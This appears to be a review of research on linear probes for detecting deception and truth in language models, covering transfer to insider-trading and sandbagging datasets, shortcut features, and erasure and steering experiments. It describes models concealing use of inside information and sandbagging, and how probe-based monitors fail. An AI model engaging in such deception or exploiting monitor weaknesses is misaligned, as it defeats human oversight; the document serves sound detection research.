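In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to train a deception probe on role-play replies and tested it on three of Apollo's other datasets. Two cover insider trading and the third covers sandbagging. In the first insider-trading dataset, the model reports on a trade and can admit or hide that it used inside information. In the second, it has already hidden this, and someone asks it to confirm that it used none.

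The role-play probe had an AUROC of 0.874 on the insider-trading confirmations, 0.706 on the insider-trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars computed the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations, the directions along which they vary most. They trained new probes on each target dataset, using only the activations' positions along these directions. The new probes reached 0.936 and 0.950 on the two insider-trading datasets and 0.869 on sandbagging. The 100 dimensions therefore held enough information to separate deceptive from honest replies, but the role-play probe had weighted them badly.

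A further experiment tested whether role-play data could produce good weights if the probe used fewer components. A greedy search started with none of the 100 components. At each step, it tried adding each remaining component, trained a probe on the role-play data, and kept the component that most improved the AUROC on the target data. It stopped when no addition raised that AUROC by more than 0.001. The search chose 8 to 15 components on average, and the AUROC rose to about 0.93 on the reports and 0.83 on sandbagging.

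The weights still came from role-play data alone, but the target labels decided which components the probe could use. There are about 7 quadrillion ways to choose 13 components from 100, so this choice is a form of training. Yoo and Skapars scored each probe on target examples that the search had not used, which guards against choosing components that score well only by chance, and they call the result an upper bound. The search diagnoses the failure by showing that role-play data can supply good weights once the misleading components are removed. It does not provide a detector for a new kind of deception, because it requires labelled examples of that kind, and a developer who had them could train on them directly.

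Simpler rules did not find these components. A probe restricted to the original probe's most heavily weighted components transferred no better than the original. Choosing the components that mattered most to a target-trained probe worked well on the reports but gave an AUROC below 0.5 on sandbagging.

A method that needs no target labels did better. GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, read the role-play examples at the two extremes of each component, described the contrast and rated how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. Nineteen components received its highest rating, 6 out of 10, in both runs. A probe using these 19 reached 0.881 on the reports and 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 78% and 25% of the gap between the original probe and the greedy search.

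It is less clear that the chosen components encode deception. GPT-5-mini described one as denying something rather than giving details, and another as hedged, defensive wording in the style of a press office. Honest people also deny things, so the search may have replaced a narrow correlate with a more widespread one. For both the reports and sandbagging, the search chose a component that GPT-5-mini described as contrasting medical leave with project updates. The two insider-trading datasets had no chosen component in common. This does not rule out a shared deception feature, because different sets of components can capture parts of the same direction, but if a few components carried that feature, one would expect some overlap.

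### Retraining can find another shortcut

Suppose the probe for harmful requests fails on a bank's chatbot, and the developer retrains it on labelled requests to that chatbot. Testers wrote the harmful requests without a greeting, while the harmless ones came from customers who began with "Hello". The retrained probe can score perfectly on held-out bank requests by detecting the greeting, even if the activations contain no information about harmfulness. Its recovery shows only that some difference between the two groups can be decoded from the activations.

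Yoo and Skapars' target-trained probes leave the same possibility open, because the researchers tested each probe on other examples from the dataset it was trained on. The greedy search gives somewhat stronger evidence. Its weights came from the role-play dataset and worked on the target dataset, so the probe must have used something the two share, though that could be a style of denial.

Other repairs have similar limits. Devbunova's paired training may have taught a probe to recognise sources. Mixed training in the ally and rival game may have taught another probe to read a bit copied from the prompt. Whitening changes which features a probe favours but does not identify them.

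To check a recovery, the developer can test the retrained probe on the original data and on a third source. A greeting detector would fail on the forum's harmful requests. Jayabahu ran a test of this kind on the version of the game with an inferred bit. From layer 28 onwards, probes trained on two wordings of the problem had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on two others. The prompt never states the bit, so simple copying can't explain this result. All four wordings require the same comparison, however, so the test is weak evidence about other inferences.

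### The model's own replies and supplied text

Training sets also differ in who wrote the text. In some, the model under study wrote the replies, while in others researchers took text from elsewhere and had the model read it, which they call off-policy data. Activations depend only on the tokens so far, so if a researcher inserts a reply that the model would have written after the same prompt, the activations are the same. Authorship matters when the model would not have written the supplied text. For example, a model that was about to answer honestly may recognise an inserted lie as false, but its activations need not contain any plan to deceive. Authorship probably matters less for a property of the text itself, such as its language.

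Kirch and colleagues study the question in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2026). Yoo and Skapars cite that paper when they say that probes with strong in-distribution scores are sometimes unreliable on new data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* offers an indirect comparison. It mainly uses supplied statements of five types as training data: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote most of them. Probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for these statements still worked on most benchmarks in which Llama lied in its own words.

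The same probes had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on two other datasets, one of sycophantic answers that the model wrote itself and one of supplied statements placed after an instruction to be dishonest. Whether the model wrote the text therefore doesn't explain which transfers succeeded. The second dataset also counts true statements as lies because they violate the instruction. A probe that tracked truth would rank these examples in reverse, so poor transfer to or from this dataset is not evidence that the model fails to represent truth.

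### Realists and instrumentalists

Realists about features hold that a concept can have its own representation inside a model, which a better probe would find. Training rewards a language model for predicting text, and tracking truth may help it do this. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and gave them some ability to track truth as a by-product. If a network computes truth once and uses the result for many subjects, a probe on that feature should work on all of them. A probe that fails on one subject has probably mixed the feature with something else.

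Realists can point to the transfer between the five types of statement, which share few words. They can also cite *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, in which a probe trained on all the domains, including the two difficult datasets, did well on each. The paper argues that when a probe transfers poorly between two domains, training on one did not find a general direction, but such a direction may still exist.

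Similar directions also appear in different models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) transferred truth and sentiment probes from one model to another using a linear map fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probes. Philosophers who explain representation in terms of information have a further reason to take such results seriously, because they think activations can represent a concept much as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that this view explains why probes are relevant.

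Instrumentalists regard a probe as a predictor whose meaning depends on the data used to train and test it. This fits Belinkov's objection to crediting a probe's score to the network alone. To instrumentalists, wide transfer shows only that a correlation holds in many settings. Transfer between models is also inconclusive, because two models trained on similar text may encode the same shortcuts.

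Instrumentalists also have a reply to the probe trained on every domain. Suppose a model has no general truth feature and encodes truth separately in each of K domains. In domain k, true statements move the activation by +1 along a direction u_k and false ones by −1, and statements from other domains don't move it along u_k at all. If these directions are perpendicular, consider the probe

w = u_1 + u_2 + … + u_K

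A probe trained jointly on several domains can appear universal by combining directions that each track truth in only one domain. Such a probe could score every true statement in its training domains +1 and every false one −1, yet score every statement in a new domain 0. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested its joint probe on new examples from the training domains, which can't rule this out. Transfer between the five types is better evidence for a shared feature, because directions that track truth only in another type would not help the probe fit its training data.

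In erasure experiments from the same paper, the researchers removed everything that a linear probe could use to predict truth in one domain, then trained new probes on the other domains. These probes were still accurate in their own domains and transferred to some others, but failed on the rest. The results suggest that the domains partly share features, since neither a single truth direction nor a completely separate direction for each domain would produce this pattern.

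A realist expects a probe that has passed many varied tests to keep working on new data, because the tests have probably isolated the concept. An instrumentalist expects this only if the correlations in the test data also hold in the new data. The unrelated-questions detector passed many varied tests in 2023 but failed on verified lies in 2026, which supports the instrumentalist's expectation.

### Criteria for a representation

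*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes the engineer's use of "representation", which is useful without further philosophy, from a more demanding one. In the demanding sense, a state must have determinate content, meaning that it is about one property and not merely statistically related to many. A probe with a shortcut does not settle whether a state meets this requirement.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science into tests. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the model uses that information in its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property.

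A probe can establish the first condition. Let H be the uncertainty of the labels and L the probe's expected cross-entropy loss on unseen examples, both in bits. The activations carry at least H − L bits of information about the label. For two balanced classes H is 1, so a loss of 0.1 means the activations carry at least 0.9 bits. But a probe that relies on a shortcut can also achieve a low loss. In the dataset of harmful questions and harmless commands, knowing whether a prompt is a question provides a full bit of information about whether it is harmful.

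To test whether a model uses information about a property, a researcher reduces that information, leaves information about other properties unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Harding gives the example of a model that continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If removing information about grammatical number makes the two equally likely, the model was using that information. If the model instead switches to "was" and "were" in the same proportions, the intervention has changed tense rather than number.

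The third test is whether correcting a suspected misrepresentation also corrects the model's error. Suppose a model labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation to represent the word as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. Philosophers disagree about whether this condition is needed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success.

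The requirement to leave other properties unchanged excludes shortcuts, but it is hard to meet. A researcher can train probes for the suspected shortcuts and check that the intervention barely changes their outputs, or intervene on cases where the concept and the shortcut disagree. If nobody can change one property without changing the other, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

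Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria specifically for beliefs. For each one, the table adds an example of something other than belief that could satisfy it. The examples for accuracy and coherence are theirs.

| Criterion | What a truth probe would have to show | What else could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct answers on settled facts that the model should know | Whether most Westerners believe the claim |
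| Coherence | Opposite answers for negations and the same answer for paraphrases | Truth in some other possible world |
| Uniformity | One way of decoding that works across subjects | Whether scientists accept the claim |
| Use | Changes in behaviour that fit a changed belief | The verdict the model is about to give |

Accuracy can be tested only on claims whose truth everyone accepts, and on such claims truth coincides with many other properties. Coherence can be tested on claims nobody can check, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it is the criterion behind CCS and has the same weakness. A representation can meet each criterion to a different degree, and the more criteria it satisfies, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

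A model might track truth piecemeal, with a direction that reverses from one subject to the next. Herrmann and Levinstein would say that such a model has beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. They add that a better theory of where to look could restore uniformity. On their account, then, whether the model uses a representation is a fact about the model, but uniformity also depends on what researchers can decode.

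Probes by themselves can't test the criterion of use, which is whether the model relies on a belief when it acts. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that belief. Belief is harder to test this way than grammar, because a belief's effect on behaviour also depends on what the model is trying to do. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one would use the same true belief to give opposite answers.

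### Erasing and adding a direction

Researchers test use by changing the activations while the model runs. Let w be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The two basic interventions are

- erasing: h′ = h − (w·h)w
- adding: h′ = h + a·w

Erasing gives all activations the same position along w, so the probe can no longer tell them apart. If the model's behaviour then changes, that behaviour depended on something along w. Adding, usually called steering, moves the activation along w by a chosen amount a and tests whether the direction can influence behaviour.

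Erasing one direction may leave the concept decodable from others. Iterative nullspace projection therefore keeps training new probes and erasing their directions until linear probes fail. Harding points out that nonlinear probes may still succeed and that the procedure can damage other features. For instance, if the direction for question form has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the supposed harm direction, erasing the harm direction shrinks the question-form direction to √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 of its length. A change in the model's refusals could then come from the damage to question form.

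Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, removed smaller pieces of the computation. They approximated parts of Gemma-2-2B with a large set of features, few of which are active at once, and traced which contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which to the next token. Removing features that mattered only for the probe lowered its mean score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the most likely next token. Removing features that mattered only for the next token changed the most likely token every time and left the probe's score at 101.8.

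Palit and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms detect a concept and produce the output. This result follows partly from their method, which selects features that contribute to one target and not the other. When they removed the features that contributed to both, the toxicity score fell by 66 points, slightly more than when they removed the probe-only features, and the token changed in 38% of cases. The experiment does show that a probe can depend on computations that have no effect on the next word, though they might still affect later words or the output on other prompts.

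### Good detectors that control behaviour poorly

A direction can be excellent for reading a concept and poor for changing behaviour even if the probe has no shortcut. Sadeghi and Becker explain why with a family of directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the class means, Σ is the within-class covariance, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction gives little weight to dimensions in which examples of the same class vary widely, because that variation makes the score noisy. As λ grows, the direction approaches that of Δμ.

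Suppose a concept shifts activations by 3 along one axis and 9 along another, and the standard deviation within each class is 1 on the first axis and 9 on the second. The best linear probe weights the axes 27 to 1. If the variation is normal and independent across axes, this probe's AUROC is 0.99, compared with 0.78 for a probe along the mean difference. But the cosine similarity between the two directions is only 0.35. Adding the probe's direction to an activation moves it almost entirely along the first axis, whereas the class means differ more along the second. If later layers rely on the second axis, this change will have little effect.

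Results from three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters fit this account. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions after scaling each one to disturb the models' predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing. Whitening, which adjusts for covariance in a similar way, may therefore improve a probe but make its direction less useful for steering.

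Poor control can also indicate a shortcut. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B questions about real and invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia". Probes separated the two kinds perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but pushing the activations along the difference between the means made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. The invented names look unusual, and the size of their input vectors alone identified 83% of the cases before any layer had processed them. Galeone and colleagues reply that one part of the network also distinguished obscure real entities from famous ones, with an AUROC of 0.993, but they acknowledge that the mean-difference direction captures differences in prompt structure.

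The same researchers found one direction that both detected and controlled whether the model put code-formatting marks around its output. They built it from the output weights for the two possible first tokens, so steering with it raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other almost by definition. Successful steering therefore doesn't establish that a direction represents a concept, since the direction may act directly on the words the model is about to produce.

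General truth directions have also proved to be a poor way to steer models. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, since a change of 0.05 multiplies the odds by only 1.05. The questions also tested only facts, while the general direction included sycophancy. One explanation in the paper is that the general direction combines specific directions and the model uses only the specific ones, as in the sum w above. A monitor could still use such a direction, because it only has to read the activations.

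Jayabahu found a similar contrast in the ally and rival game. On a model instructed to deceive rivals, the direction of the better probe, trained on both roles, influenced the answers less than the ally-trained probe's direction did. When the true bit was 1 and the model was pushed along the better probe's direction at layer 32, the share of truthful answers to rivals ranged only from 37% to 52% across push strengths, compared with 16% to 93% for the ally-trained direction. On the Gemma model that had learned through rewards to deceive, pushing along the better probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Each push had the same sign whatever the true bit was, so it could have made the answer "1" more likely without affecting anything that represents the truth.
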